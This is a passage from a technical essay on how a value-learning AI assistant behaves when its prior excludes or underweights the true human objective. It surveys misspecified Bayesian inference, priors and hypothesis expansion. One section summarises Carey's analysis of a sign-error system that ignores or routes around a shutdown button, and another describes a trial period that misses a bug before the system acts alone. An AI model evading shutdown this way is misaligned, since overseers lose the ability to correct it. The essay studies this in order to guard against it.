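If the program keeps only its current list of candidates, it permanently loses any objective that a bad start or a poor approximation removes. It can recover such an objective if it stores Nora's choices and periodically starts again from the original prior.

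### What the posterior settles on

When the prior excludes the true objective, Bayesian updating still shifts probability among the remaining hypotheses. The log odds between any two move on average toward the one with the smaller KL divergence from the true distribution, by the difference between their divergences. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, even if they are all far from it.

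*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) studies this limit without assuming that the model is correct. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to very large hypothesis spaces and finds how fast the posterior contracts. Its main condition is the same as that of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, except that the required prior mass must lie close to the best available hypothesis rather than the truth. *On rates of convergence for posterior distributions under misspecification* (Lian) reaches similar rates by a different proof.

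Excluding the true objective doesn't make the learner less confident. Suppose Nora cares only about legroom, which the designers left out, and she takes the train on the 55% of days when it has more. The assistant considers two objectives. Under the first, she takes the train with probability 0.731, and under the second, with probability 0.269. Each train journey adds one nat in favour of the first objective and each flight subtracts one, so the average is 0.1 nats per choice. After 1,000 choices, the log odds are typically around 100 nats, which makes the assistant almost certain of the first objective. Yet that objective predicts that she takes the train 73% of the time, and she took it 55% of the time. The posterior doesn't reflect this mismatch because it only compares the two objectives, and the second fits even worse.

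Berk showed that several hypotheses may remain in the limit, and that the posterior need not converge on any distribution over them. This happens in the example if the train has more legroom on exactly half the days. The two objectives are then equally far from the truth, and the log odds move up or down by one nat with each choice, with no trend. After 1,000 choices, there is an 87% chance that the assistant is more than 99% sure of one objective. Given enough time, it will become equally sure of the other, and it will keep switching between them.

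A learner can sometimes reach the right answer even when none of its hypotheses is entirely true. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still find the correct curve through noisy data, because the hypothesis closest to the truth still has the right curve.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm results when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. A simulated human demonstrated the best route from a limited set across 20-by-20 grids containing lava, while the robot assumed a different set. The robot's prior always included the true reward function. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, since the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter its route. Robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and those that assumed too many tended to be underconfident.

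The mistakes were harmful when the best route was unavailable to the human and the human's real set of routes and the set the robot assumed each contained routes missing from the other. Regret could then be ten times the worst seen for similar types of mistake. In the most extreme case, the human's best available route was the worst in the robot's assumed set under the true reward function, so the robot's beliefs shifted strongly towards the opposite objective. A small, believable bias could cause a similar failure. In one grid, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, and had to demonstrate a long one through lava. The robot assumed that the human had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and learned a badly wrong reward function. It was also less certain than it would have been with the right set, so exclusion doesn't always produce false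 confidence.

These results concern a learner that only observes. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study a learner whose actions affect its data, and note that these actions sometimes never converge.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

A confident mistake matters less if the user can stop the system. One argument for value learning is that a system uncertain about its objective has a reason to accept a shutdown order, since the order is evidence that its plan is bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this reason can disappear when the true reward function is missing from its prior.

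In Carey's game, the system chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a bold one whose value depends on θ, a number that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action. With probability 90%, the system has the correct reward formula. With probability 10%, its formula has a sign error, and it assigns no probability to that error.

| System's formula for the bold action | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
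|---|---|---|
| Correct: 2 − 52θ | 2 | −50 |
| Faulty: 2 + 52θ | 2 | 54 |

A working system learns θ from the recommendation and does well. A faulty system prefers the bold action whatever it believes about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. With probability 5%, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no human policy can make the expected value positive. The best possible is about −1.05.

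Carey then adds a button that lets the human shut the system down after it has started the bold action. Shutdown is worth 0. If the system decides for itself whether to obey, the button changes nothing, because a faulty system calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and ignores the order. If the designers hard-code the system to obey, the human can recommend the cautious action and order a shutdown whenever the system does otherwise. This policy yields 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

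Hard-coding the shutdown button works only if the system can't avoid it. When Carey gives the faulty system a way around the state where the button works, the system takes it, and the expected value is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down, so the human gets nothing from it. The system can instead be made indifferent to shutdown by giving it the reward it expected from continuing. This works if the detour slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

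The conclusion depends on the game's severe numbers. If the chance of a faulty formula were below about 5.9%, some human policy would have positive value even without a button. More generally, giving a hypothesis a little prior mass can have a very different effect from giving it none. Carey's system assumes that the human makes mistakes less than 1% of the time, so a shutdown order is at least 99 times as likely if the bold action is worth −50 as it is under the faulty formula. If the faulty system gave the −50 hypothesis a prior of about 1.1%, one shutdown order would make stopping the better choice, even if the system were otherwise sure of gaining 54. Counting the earlier recommendation as well, a prior of about 0.01% would be enough, but with a prior of zero, no number of orders would make stopping the better choice.

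Earlier theorems had shown that a value learner does no harm on average when it departs from human orders. Carey points out that these theorems assume a correct posterior, which designers who rely on approximations can't guarantee. Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior and the reward formula are wrong.

### Low mass, zero mass and prohibition

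A learner with a low prior on the true objective can look exactly like one that has excluded it. The table shows the typical posterior probability of the true objective against the distant rival.

| Choices seen | Prior of 10⁻⁶ | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 20 | 1% | 0 |
| 30 | 51% | 0 |
| 40 | 99% | 0 |

If both assistants act on their most probable objective, they make the same bookings for about the first 30 choices. A designer who tested them for 20 choices would see no difference, so over that period the low prior amounts to effective exclusion. After 40 choices, the assistant with the low prior has almost certainly found the right objective, while the other has grown more confident in the wrong one.

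Designers sometimes want a probability to be zero because they want the system never to take a certain action. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare such a prohibition with a strong prior against the action, using the example of an assistant deciding whether to send a confidential document. The assistant learns how often people approve of sending it in a given situation, which in this case is never.

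The agent starts with a Beta prior, a standard distribution over unknown frequencies. The prior works like a record of past occasions, with α approvals and b disapprovals. After n further disapprovals, the agent estimates the frequency of approval at α/(α + b + n), and sends the document with that probability. The expected number of violations over J occasions is the sum of these probabilities, which is about

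α ln(1 + J/(α + b))

For large J this grows like α ln J. Increasing b makes violations rarer, but the total still grows without limit. With α = 1 and b = 10,000, the agent expects its first violation by about the 17,000th occasion and its second by about the 64,000th.

The violations continue because a Beta prior spreads its mass over all frequencies and gives no mass to exactly zero. The agent's estimate approaches zero too slowly for the total to stay finite. Brennan and colleagues also consider a prior that puts probability q on "people never approve" and spreads the rest as before. The expected total number of violations then always stays below ln(1/q), which is the earlier limit on total prediction error with q as the prior mass of the truth. Even without a prohibition, then, a prior that gives the exact rule positive mass keeps the expected number finite, although only a prohibition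 guarantees none.

A prohibition has a downside when the rule is mistaken. The table shows results for a deployment of 100 copies of the agent over 139 occasions. In the column for a correct rule, one violation by any copy ends the deployment. In the column for a mistaken rule, people approve of the action 5% of the time, and the deployment ends if no copy takes the action on one of those occasions.

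| Prior against the action | Expected violations per copy, rule correct | Survival, rule correct | Survival, rule mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, b = 1 | 4.5 | below 0.01% | 92% |
| α = 1, b = 100 | 0.87 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| α = 1, b = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% on "never" | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The priors that protect best when the rule is right are among the worst when it is wrong. Later training that rewards only finishing the task doesn't affect a prohibition, but the priors differ in how well they withstand it. After 100 disapprovals, an agent that began with α = b = 1 typically commits its first violation within 12 rounds of such training. With b = 10,000, this takes about 119 rounds. The prior with 99% on "never" lasts no longer than 12 rounds, because a single reward for the action rules out "never".

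These results depend on strong assumptions. The environment is stationary and its states are independent over time. All copies face the same state at once, and any copy that takes the unrewarded action leaves no successors. The main theorems treat the population as a continuum, so some copies always take each action that has positive probability. Under these conditions, the best policy for the population is to take each action as often as people reward it, which is why the agent keeps sending the document at a low rate.

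An assistant that instead chose the action with the higher expected reward would stop sending the document once its estimate fell below one half, if approval and disapproval mattered equally. The α ln J result therefore applies to agents that act at random in proportion to their beliefs. Language models that sample their outputs are similar in that respect, but Brennan and colleagues tested the theory only on small neural networks and don't claim that deployed models work this way.

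### Treating a poor fit as a warning

A prohibition helps only with actions the designers can name in advance. For objectives they didn't think of, the assistant needs some sign that its hypothesis space is incomplete. The obvious sign is that none of its hypotheses predicts well.

Bobu and colleagues built an early version of this idea. Their human model makes a movement's probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the objective. At β = 0 the human acts at random, and at high β the human follows the objective closely. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the objective. If a person cares about a feature missing from the robot's set of objectives, their movements look almost random under every objective in the set, so the inferred β is low for all of them. At β = 0 every objective gives the same likelihood, so the robot's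 beliefs about the objective stay at the prior.

This would have helped in the example of Nora's legroom. She took the train half the time, and the assistant's fixed noise level made it treat each choice as strong evidence for one objective or the other. A hypothesis that her choices are random with respect to both objectives would gain an average of 0.12 nats per choice over each objective, or 24 nats over 200 choices.

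In a test of the method, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they steered the cup away from the laptop, which the robot's model included as a feature, the robot assigned high probability to the right weights and inferred a high β. In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights and favored the lowest values of β.

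Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for corrections during a task, which judges a push by how efficiently it changes the features in the robot's model. In one example, a person kept pushing the arm to hold a cup upright, but the model's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about distance and its movements oscillated. With an estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes. It still didn't learn to hold the cup upright, so the method reduces the harm from a missing objective but doesn't add the objective to the model. The robot can then ask for clarification or carry on as before.

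The method also becomes less sensitive as the hypothesis space grows. Bobu and colleagues warn that in an expressive space, some hypothesis will explain almost any single input, so it takes many varied inputs to show that no hypothesis explains them all. If "avoid flying" is missing, the emissions objective fits Nora's choices between planes and trains perfectly, so the method gives no warning.

Carey gives an even worse case. Suppose a system obeys a human for a trial period and then acts for itself only if its model predicted the human's actions well. If a bug makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will be perfect. The trial will miss the bug, because a test of fit can find only errors that affect the predictions. When the system takes over, it may perform the bad action every time.

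### Adding hypotheses during learning

An assistant that suspects something is missing has to decide whether it is worth searching for. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The learner sees inputs numbered 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1. At first it considers only threshold rules, which label everything from some number upwards as 1. It can accept a penalty to expand to a larger family of rules, in which the 1s may also stop at an upper limit. A failed prediction might be due to a random error, a permanent exception at one input, a change of threshold or an upper limit.

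Suppose p is the probability that the learner needs the richer family and H is the number of predictions left. Let Δ be the loss per prediction from staying when expansion is needed, and δ the loss per prediction from expanding when it isn't. Expanding now instead of never is worth

H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − price

With p = 0.7, Δ = 0.1 nats, δ = 0.01 nats and a one-time loss of 5 nats, expanding the set of hypotheses is worthwhile only if at least 75 predictions remain. An assistant due for replacement after 50 trips should therefore keep its old hypotheses, even though they are probably inadequate.

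Li and colleagues find this gap between belief and action throughout their environment, except at the lowest penalties for expanding. One repeated anomaly can make the richer family the more probable explanation long before expanding is worthwhile. In one history, a threshold of 4 fits everything except two labels at input 15. The posterior probability is 71% for an upper limit and 21% for an exception at that input. With a penalty of 4 nats and 30 predictions left, the learner should wait for the label if the next input is 16, where the two explanations disagree, but expand immediately if it is 2, where they agree.

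Small transformers trained in this environment learned from the rewards alone when to expand. Pretrained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did worse. Their predictions shifted as failures accumulated, but their decisions about expanding did not change when they were given only the history. Three models correctly weighed the expected gain against the price and the remaining horizon, but only when the prompt stated the gain and they reasoned at length. Only one model finished its reasoning when given the history alone, and it failed to estimate the gain. These are small models for 2026, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

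Accuracy is also the wrong measure of how much a value learner gains by expanding its family of hypotheses. If the missing objective concerns a rare disaster, keeping the current family could lose an enormous amount of reward even though the loss in accuracy is only a tiny number of nats. Li and colleagues' learner also already has a richer family available, whereas designers who have never thought of legroom can't include it in any family they write.

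A language model can propose candidate goals that nobody listed beforehand. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in "open-universe assistance games", which replace the single fixed goal of an ordinary assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A user might begin by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later rule out dairy.

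In Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, a language model proposes sets of goals that fit the latest dialogue, including goals the user has only implied. It then removes those that seem unlikely or no longer relevant, and ranks the rest to guide what the assistant does or asks next. In one version, the model compares goal sets in pairs and the program scores each set by the share of comparisons it wins. This only approximates Bayesian inference, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that it converges.

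An experiment on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that good ranking can't make up for a missing hypothesis. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates, ranking them by pairs chose it every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate ten candidates itself, without that guarantee, ranking by pairs fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. In larger tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that didn't track goals explicitly, at a slightly higher cost. Language models did most of the scoring, although a small comparison with human judges gave similar rankings.

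Proposals based on the data can also find objectives that random sampling would miss. If a language model that has read Nora's messages has a 1% chance of naming her true objective on each independent attempt, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including it, even if the objective's prior is 10⁻⁶. The assistant can keep that prior when it adds the objective. If the assistant has stored 100 of her choices, they supply about 46 nats of evidence for the true objective over the distant rival, far more than the 14 needed to overcome its low prior.

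Setting the prior after seeing the choices would be a mistake, because a proposal tailored to 100 past bookings will fit them whether or not it is true. The designers need to fix a rule for assigning priors beforehand, such as one based on description length. Without such a rule, the assistant should count only the choices Nora makes after the proposal, and a true objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ would again need about 30 of them.

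## Dividing prior mass between breadth and accuracy

Designers who start with a broader prior will have to add fewer objectives during learning. How much accuracy they lose depends on how they divide the prior mass.

### Equal shares for every possibility

Suppose every trip has ten yes/no features, such as whether it is cheap, fast or direct. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of trip, and Nora finds each kind either acceptable or unacceptable. The broadest hypothesis space contains every way of labelling these kinds, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in total. A uniform prior over the labellings excludes none of them, and ln(1/w) for the true labelling is about 710 nats.

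An assistant with this prior never learns anything about kinds of trip it hasn't seen. For any unseen kind, the labellings that fit Nora's answers so far come in pairs that differ only on that kind, with one accepting it and the other rejecting it. The assistant therefore gives acceptance a 50% chance, even after 1,023 answers. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves the general result. In its example, someone with a uniform prior over the sky's colours who has seen a blue sky for 1,000 years still thinks the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

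A uniform prior over labellings prevents generalization because it makes every label independent of the rest, not because it gives the true labelling little mass. The uniform prior over 10⁴⁰⁰ objectives in *AssistanceZero* gives the truth even less mass, but each of those objectives has implications for many situations, so evidence from one situation can carry over to another.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. The best known, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, is that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible two-way labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such theorems need a very strong assumption that structure is absent, such as a uniform distribution over labellings. The theorems show that a prior has to favour some possibilities over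 others, but they don't rule out successful learning in a world with structure.

### A narrow class of rules

Suppose the designers consider only rules that require, forbid or ignore each of the ten features, such as "cheap and direct, and the rest doesn't matter". There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, so a uniform prior over them gives the true rule a log probability of about −11 nats.

This assistant generalises quickly. If Nora accepts one trip, 1,024 rules remain, because for each feature the rule must either ignore it or require the value that trip had. If she then accepts a trip that differs in five features, the rule must ignore those five, which leaves 32 rules. All 32 accept any trip that shares the other five features, so the assistant knows that 32 kinds of trip are acceptable after seeing two. If it always predicts what most of the remaining rules predict, it makes at most 15 mistakes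 over all 1,024 kinds, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. Random guessing would produce about 512 mistakes.

But the guarantee holds only if Nora follows such a rule. Suppose she accepts any trip that is cheap or fast. She takes a cheap, slow trip and an expensive, fast one, but turns down an otherwise identical trip that is expensive and slow. No rule in the class fits all three answers, so the assistant has excluded her objective.

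### Reserving a little for broader classes

The designers can combine the two priors by putting 99% of the mass on the narrow class and 1% on a broader one. If the truth is in the narrow class, its mass is multiplied by 0.99, which adds ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats to the evidence needed. If the truth is in the broader class, its mass is a hundredth of what it would have been if that class had the whole prior, which adds ln(100) = 4.6 nats. Overcoming the distant rival of the earlier examples would then take about ten more choices.

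The table splits the prior across three classes. The middle one contains pairs of rules joined by "or", including "cheap or fast".

| Class | Candidates | Share of prior | Cost within the class (nats) | Cost of the share (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 59,049 | 98.99% | 11.0 | 0.01 | 11.0 |
| Two rules joined by "or" | 1.7 billion | 1% | 21.3 | 4.6 | 25.9 |
| Every labelling | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 0.01% | 709.8 | 9.2 | 719.0 |

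Most of the loss from breadth comes from finding the truth within its class, and a reserve doesn't reduce that loss. For a continuous class with 100 parameters, the earlier formula gives 345 nats after 1,000 observations, far more than the 4.6 nats above. The last row is the extreme case. Its 0.01% of prior mass ensures that the assistant always has a hypothesis left, whatever answers it gets, but the assistant still can't predict Nora's preferences if they have no pattern.

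The designers can extend the list of classes indefinitely. If the k-th class gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), the shares add up to one. If the true objective is in the thousandth class, that class's share lowers its log prior by only 13.8 nats.

These drawbacks are temporary only if the evidence can distinguish the classes. Suppose every fast trip Nora has considered was also cheap. "Cheap" and "cheap or fast" then fit her answers equally well, but the prior in the table gives "cheap" about three million times as much mass as "cheap or fast". That ratio won't change until she considers a fast, expensive trip. If the assistant is booking for her by then, it will reject that trip.

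### Shorter descriptions get more mass

The simplicity prior applies the same idea to everything that can be described. It gives a mass of about 2^(−K) to an objective that takes K bits to describe, so each additional bit lowers the log mass by 0.69 nats. The masses sum to at most one as long as no description is the beginning of another. The three classes in the table roughly follow this pattern, since specifying a single rule takes about 16 bits, a pair about 31 and an arbitrary labelling 1,024.

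Solomonoff's prior covers everything a computer program could generate. Nobody can compute it exactly, but practical approximations measure description length in a restricted language. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats guessing on average when problems are drawn from this prior, but they call the result "extremely weak". They find it more useful to choose the simplest labelling that fits the data, which works well on structured problems if the learner sees the right examples.

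They illustrate the last condition with 16 cases described by four yes/no features, where the correct label is the first feature. A learner that sees only the eight cases where that feature is "no" concludes that the answer is always "no", and gets the other eight wrong. If a coin toss decides which cases it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. Nora's bookings are not a random sample of trips, so a simplicity prior will tend to favor objectives that leave out whatever has never made a difference to her choices.

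### How long a description human values need

The mass that a simplicity prior gives the true objective depends on how complicated human values are. Arbital's *Complexity of value* sets out the view that they are very complicated. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that these don't reduce to one another or to any simple principle. It adds that value is fragile. If it took 1,000 bytes to specify worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, for instance because the missing bytes included the requirement that someone be conscious.

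A 1,000-byte objective has a prior of 2^(−8,000), or about 10^(−2,408), which takes 5,545 nats of evidence to overcome. Choices as noisy as Nora's provide at most 0.11 nats each, as shown earlier, so identifying the objective takes at least 50,000 choices, or about 14 a day for ten years. The number of choices grows in proportion to description length, so a one-megabyte objective would take at least 50 million.

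Those figures are large but not hopeless for a system that learns from many people. A worse problem, which Arbital also raises, is that the data may never depend on some of the bytes. If 50 bytes make no difference to any recorded choice, about 10¹²⁰ candidates of the same length fit the data equally well. A simplicity prior gives them all the same mass, so it doesn't help pick out the true one. If value is as fragile as Arbital suggests, optimizing most of them could produce worthless outcomes.

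Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by a different route. Nayebi considers N agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages until they approximately agree about M separate objectives. For some objectives and starting beliefs, they need to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

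where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. This may seem to conflict with the logarithmic costs in this analysis, but it doesn't. If each of M objectives has ten possible versions, there are 10^M combinations, whose logarithm is also proportional to M. The bound grows only linearly with the number of objectives, so "intractable" seems too strong unless that number is enormous. Nayebi does consider such a case, with as many objectives as there are states of the world.

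The opposing view is that a learner may already have most of the description. *Alignment By Default* observes that neural networks trained only to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, perhaps as a single direction in their internal activity. It explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. It gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values just as simply. If they do, the description only has to point to the right part of the network. If that takes 100 bits, the prior is about 10⁻³⁰ and the minimum number of choices falls from 50,000 to about 625.

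The two views are more compatible than they sound because they concern different description lengths. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* is that a one-dimensional "goodness" direction inside a model doesn't show that goodness is simple, since the direction has meaning only in combination with the rest of the model. Values could take megabytes to describe from scratch but 100 bits to describe to a system that already models people well. If the designers build the prior on such a system, only the second length matters for w.

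A short description of human values doesn't guarantee them enough prior mass, because their rivals may have short descriptions too. *Alignment By Default* points out that any data about what people want also fit the process that collected them, as in the earlier example of real and recorded harm. A good predictive model may represent that process as simply as it represents human values, in which case the true objective and its most dangerous rival both gain mass. The essay's hope is that the data are good enough to direct training towards human values but too noisy to reveal the collection process. It gives this a 10–20% chance of working even if the simple representation of human values exists, and warns that there may be no such level of noise.

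### Language models as a source of prior mass

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so it can assign a prior to a written description of an objective. Suppose a description of what Nora wants takes 20 words, and the model gives each word a typical probability of one in ten. The description then has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, or a negative log probability of 46 nats. If each word were chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the negative log probability would be 216 nats. Other sentences with the same meaning add to the objective's prior mass.

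*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes the stronger claim that GPT-4 already came close to providing an explicit function for judging outcomes by human values. The essay treats getting an AI to care about that function as a separate problem. For a value learner, this is good news about w, because designers no longer have to think of an objective themselves if a language model can express it.

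Research on what these models contain is mixed. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of values in models' internal activity and altered those representations to see how behaviour changed. It found structured representations that connect abstract values to concrete decisions, which a useful prior would need. But *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some models mix up moral, grammatical and economic value. A designer who used such a model's representation of "good" as the objective would get something close to the true objective but different from it.

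Trade-offs are another weak point. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* that tests asking about one value at a time miss how a model ranks competing values. A model could pass separate questions about cost, time and emissions but still put most of its mass on the wrong balance between them, and that balance decides Nora's bookings.

The most direct way to measure a model's prior is to give it data that fits competing explanations equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (NeurIPS 2025) shows language models preference data in which a deep value, such as a moral principle, is deliberately correlated with a superficial feature, then tests which of the two the models have generalised. If the correlation is perfect, both explanations have the same likelihood, so the result depends only on the model's prior.

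A language model's probabilities also reflect what people write about, so it may give very little mass to wants that people rarely put into words. The mixture from earlier guards against this with only a small penalty. If the designers give 99% of the weight to the language model's prior and 1% to a plain simplicity prior, the negative log prior of an objective that the language model badly underrates is at most 4.6 nats higher than under the simplicity prior alone.

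### When two sources disagree

Suppose Nora says she wants the shortest possible flights, but her past bookings suggest that she wants the cheapest. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods. If one source is misleading, however, every objective may fit at least one of them very badly, and the result can be meaningless. In early work on this problem, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, asked what a distribution over objectives should look like when two inferred reward functions conflict. They list four requirements:

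- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include every intermediate trade-off between features.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it too.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely.

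Their example of the second requirement has four flights, which cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. One source gives an hour nine times the weight of a dollar, which makes the one-hour flight best. The other reverses the weights, which makes the $1 flight best. With equal weights, the five-hour flight is best, and if an hour counts twice as much as a dollar, the two-hour flight is best. An assistant whose distribution contains only the two original reward functions would never expect its user to prefer the five-hour or two-hour flight.

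Meeting the first requirement lowers the true objective's log prior by only a few nats. If the sources disagree about ten features, there are 1,024 combinations, and dividing the prior equally among them lowers the true one's log prior by 6.9 nats. However, the first and third requirements can conflict.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which favours the third requirement. It simulates a batch of behaviour from two agents, one following each reward function, and infers the single reward function that best explains the batch. It repeats this with different proportions of behaviour from each agent. Each inferred reward function leads to a blend of the two recommended behaviours, so following it can't turn out worse than following the worse source. A broader variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that follow the feature-by-feature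 combinations.

One experiment compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast, and no step is reversible. Each method produces a distribution over reward functions, and a planner penalises any action that would make those functions harder to satisfy. In one test, the first source's reward function gives cake 3 points and the second's gives toast 3 points. Both give pasta 1 point and the remaining food 0. If each source is wrong about its favourite, the person wants only pasta. The agent kept the flour under the four methods that include this possibility. It made dough under MIRD and the other two, because no reward function in their distributions makes pasta the best choice.

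The right result depends on how far the sources can be trusted. Keeping the flour protects against errors in both sources, while making dough acts on what both imply. No distribution can satisfy both the first requirement and the strictest form of the third in this kitchen. Giving pasta a tiny probability is not enough either, because the planner weights each loss by its probability. At 1%, the penalty for using up the flour would be about a hundredth of its full size, and the agent would probably make the dough anyway.

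Too much breadth can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. In another test, both sources favoured cake, one of them only weakly. A method that treated each source as the truth plus normally distributed noise put about 22% of its probability on the person disliking cake, and the agent didn't bake one. The other six methods succeeded. When the sources favoured different foods with unequal strength, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the stronger preference dominate, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing. These results come from one toy problem with five random seeds, so they are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for ranking the methods.

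### Probability for objectives nobody has formulated

All these priors spread mass over objectives that someone, or some language, can already express. Philosophers of science have discussed whether to reserve probability for hypotheses that nobody has expressed yet. In 1970, Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but advised against assigning it a numerical probability. John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability, and worried that later theories would get less and less.

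Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) formalize this in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. In their example, a food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes from a clean kitchen are infected and 20% from a dirty one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. This result has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is dirty, so she should be almost certain that it is dirty. Then she realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive. She takes some probability from the catch-all hypothesis for this new one and leaves the ratio between the old two unchanged. If all three have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

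Before the inspector thought of the strips, she couldn't have learned anything from the catch-all. "Something else" gives no definite probability to five positive tests, so Bayes' rule can't update it. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and assign no values to its prior or likelihood. The inspector can still compare the hypotheses on her list, but only by assuming that one of them is true. Nora's assistant could likewise work out that emissions is four times as probable as cost, but not whether the two together have 99% of the probability or 1%.

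Designers could have the catch-all assign 50% probability to each of Nora's choices, like the random-choice hypothesis in the legroom example. This would let the assistant detect a poor fit, but it would treat Nora as choosing at random rather than wanting something the designers forgot.

Drawing on the reserve creates a further problem. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that a learner who uses Wenmackers and Romeijn's method may never converge on correct predictions, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Suppose the truth is a fair coin. After 30 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that fits all 30 perfectly and makes a biased prediction about the next one. Its likelihood advantage over the fair coin is a billion to one, enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. Further tosses will refute it, but another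 such hypothesis can then replace it, and this can repeat forever. Limiting the total reserve doesn't prevent this, because a hypothesis proposed after more tosses can have a larger likelihood advantage, which offsets its smaller prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose limiting the reserve and also treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. A new hypothesis then gains weight only from its later predictions. They prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the learner's predictions of the next outcome converge on the truth. However, the inspector's first five tests no longer count in favour of contaminated strips. She would need five more positive results to favour that explanation over the dirty kitchen by the same factor of 3,125.

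She could keep the old evidence by using the earlier remedy of fixing a rule for priors in advance, such as a simplicity prior. A hypothesis that spells out the results of 30 coin tosses takes about 30 more bits to describe than one that doesn't, so its prior is lower by a factor of a billion, which cancels its gain in likelihood. "The strips are contaminated" is short however many dishes she has tested, so its prior isn't lowered in this way.

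## When the learner must act to get its evidence

So far, the assistant has observed Nora's choices regardless of what it believed. Once it does the booking itself, it mostly sees the results of its own decisions, which depend on its beliefs. A low prior on the true objective can then prevent the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct that prior.

The ln(1/w) limit still holds for such an assistant, but it covers only predictions about what actually happens. If the assistant books the same flight every week, and every objective on its list predicts the same rating from Nora, its posterior never changes, even if there is a train she would much prefer. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar gap for AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by Bayesian reasoning over every computable environment. The known guarantees for its actions, unlike the one for its predictions, all assume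 realisability.

### A wait of 1/w rounds

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example of how long the evidence can take to arrive. In a travel version of the example, the assistant books either Nora's usual flight or a sleeper train each week, and she rates the trip. The assistant considers a million objectives, each with a prior of 10⁻⁶. The flight is worth 0.5 under every objective, while the sleeper is worth 1 under the true objective and at most 0.4 under the others.

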